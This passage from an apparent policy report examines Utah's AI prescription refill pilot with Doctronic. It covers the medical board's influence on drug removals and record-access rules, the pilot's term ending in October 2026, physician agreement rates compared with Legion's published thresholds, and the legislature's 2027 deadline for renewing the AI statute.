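| Removal of flecainide | Fairly strong, though outside clinicians also advised it |
| Removal of butalbital | Unclear |
| Extra steps for certain drugs, such as anticoagulants | Fairly strong, for the same reason as flecainide |
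| Better use of health records and closer contact with the patient's usual care | Strong in subject and timing |
| Clearer terms on liability | Partial, because legal scholars had raised the same problem |
| Outside validation of Doctronic's data | Weak, because the clearest requests came from others |

The board probably did not cause the new threshold, which looks like the biggest concession, because the idea seems to predate the board's criticism. *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, the law firm Hooper Lundy's note on the launch, already describes physicians reviewing the first 250 prescriptions "in each drug class". The AI office may still have made the stricter count binding later with the board's criticism in mind.

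The removal of flecainide is easier to connect with the board, whose members had publicly criticised similar drugs. One drug, most likely flecainide, had been removed by the time of the June slides. The office's list of changes in October also included butalbital, with no reason given.

Health records are most relevant to the board's argument that every renewal requires reassessment. On 6 May, fifteen days after the state refused to suspend the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether to make the pilot conditional on access to each patient's electronic health record (EHR) from an in-person provider. The June slides list "improved EHR and continuity of care requirements" among the pilot's enhancements.

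That phrase could describe several different rules. Doctronic might have to obtain the record before every renewal, ask the patient to share it if she can, or send her usual doctor a note afterwards. Only the first would fully address the board's concern, because it would give the software and the reviewing physician something to check the patient's answers against. A note sent afterwards would help the doctor catch a mistake but would not prevent it. The AI office's October answer on changes to the contract covers the threshold and the two drugs but not records. The office may have changed the requirement separately, under its power to amend the safety protocol.

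The office now says its contracts prohibit companies from broadly disclaiming responsibility for medical harm in their terms of use, which partly addresses the members' concern in March about who would be liable. But the announced changes leave in place the licensing division's promise not to discipline named prescribers. The April letter did not mention that promise.

The AI office also requires companies in the acne and pelvic floor pilots to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which physicians must go back to reviewing every case. It does not list this rule for renewals, and Doctronic's original agreement has no such deadline. Extending the 24-hour rule to Doctronic would be an obvious improvement, and the board could recommend it without reopening the argument about whether the pilot should exist.

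### The end of the first term

Doctronic's first 12 months ended around 24 October 2026. To continue, the company had to ask the AI office for an extension by about 24 September, a week after the board's September meeting.

In October the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy still gave the pilot's dates as October 2025 to October 2026. It said any continuation would be "a decision this office has to make rather than an automatic renewal". By early December neither the state nor Doctronic appears to have announced an extension, a refusal or new terms.

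An extension is more likely. The state was adding pilots that month, and it described Doctronic's service as current in its October answers. Ending the country's best-known AI prescribing pilot would probably have attracted some attention. But this evidence is weak, and an extension could have come with conditions that only the parties to the agreement have seen.

Without an extension, the relief would end and the usual rules would apply again. Doctronic could still offer visits with its licensed physicians, and a doctor could still use software to help prepare a renewal. The company could no longer rely on the terms that treat the chatbot's questions as a sufficient medical history. Its final report to the state would have been due by late November.

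An extension would be a good time to fill the gaps in the original agreement. The AI office could set a minimum agreement rate, require prompt reports of harm and ask for the working group's advice before Phase Two. The group could recommend all of these changes, but the office is not required to consult the group.

### Has Phase Two begun?

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy last explicitly stated the pilot's phase in the spring, when it reported that the pilot was still in Phase One. In October the office explained how a medication group could move to Phase Two with the office's approval, but it did not report that any group had moved.

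The low number of renewals makes a move unlikely. Doctronic's system had completed fewer than 600 by the end of September, so at most two of the nine groups could have reached 250. The cardiovascular group may have been close to that number, because blood-pressure and cholesterol drugs are so common.

At the pace of the first nine months, about 67 renewals a month, it would take nearly three years for all nine groups to qualify, and longer if patients kept renewing the same few drugs. The signed agreement can last only two years, so unless demand rises sharply, a doctor will still be checking many kinds of renewal in advance when it ends. The stricter count may delay unsupervised renewals longer than the board's ratified letter has.

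The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also has to decide what result is good enough. It has published minimum agreement rates for Legion but not for Doctronic. The office says physicians must agree with Legion's system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

Doctronic's early results would fail that test. Its system agreed with the first physician 91% of the time, which would mean about 22 disagreements in 250 recommended renewals. Agreement rose to 97% after a second physician reviewed the doubtful cases, which would mean seven or eight. The comparison is imperfect because Legion has a much narrower list of drugs and the two companies may count disagreements differently. But a broader list hardly justifies a lower standard, and the board could fairly ask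 the AI office why only Legion has a published pass mark.

### The legislature's turn

The AI office's annual report to the legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee was due before 30 November 2026. The report must cover the office's findings, its current agreements and any legislation it recommends. This was the first one due since patients began using Doctronic's service, and so the first that could draw on results from the pilot.

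Legislators also have a deadline, because the AI statute is due to lapse on 1 July 2027. At least one agreement the state signed under the statute runs past that date, since Nolla's pilot continues until 5 October 2027.

The two contracts treat a change in the law differently. The Doctronic contract ends on the day a new law takes effect if that law undermines it and the parties cannot agree on a replacement (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). Nolla's would continue while the parties negotiated an amendment, and would end when the law took effect or when they gave up negotiating, whichever came later. Even so, a contract probably could not preserve an exemption for long after the legislature had repealed the power to grant it.

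Lawmakers who want the pilots to run their full course will need to renew the act in the session that begins in January 2027. They could use the same bill to settle the medical board's role. Two sentences would be enough to require the AI office to consult the board before it signs a medical agreement or moves a pilot to a new phase, and to publish the board's advice. Giving the board a veto would be a much bigger change, because it would then have more power over one company's pilot than it has over most of the licensing division's work.

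The board may itself recommend changes in the law to Steinagel at any time, and the AI office has already asked for the board's views on liability, professional conduct and unlicensed practice.
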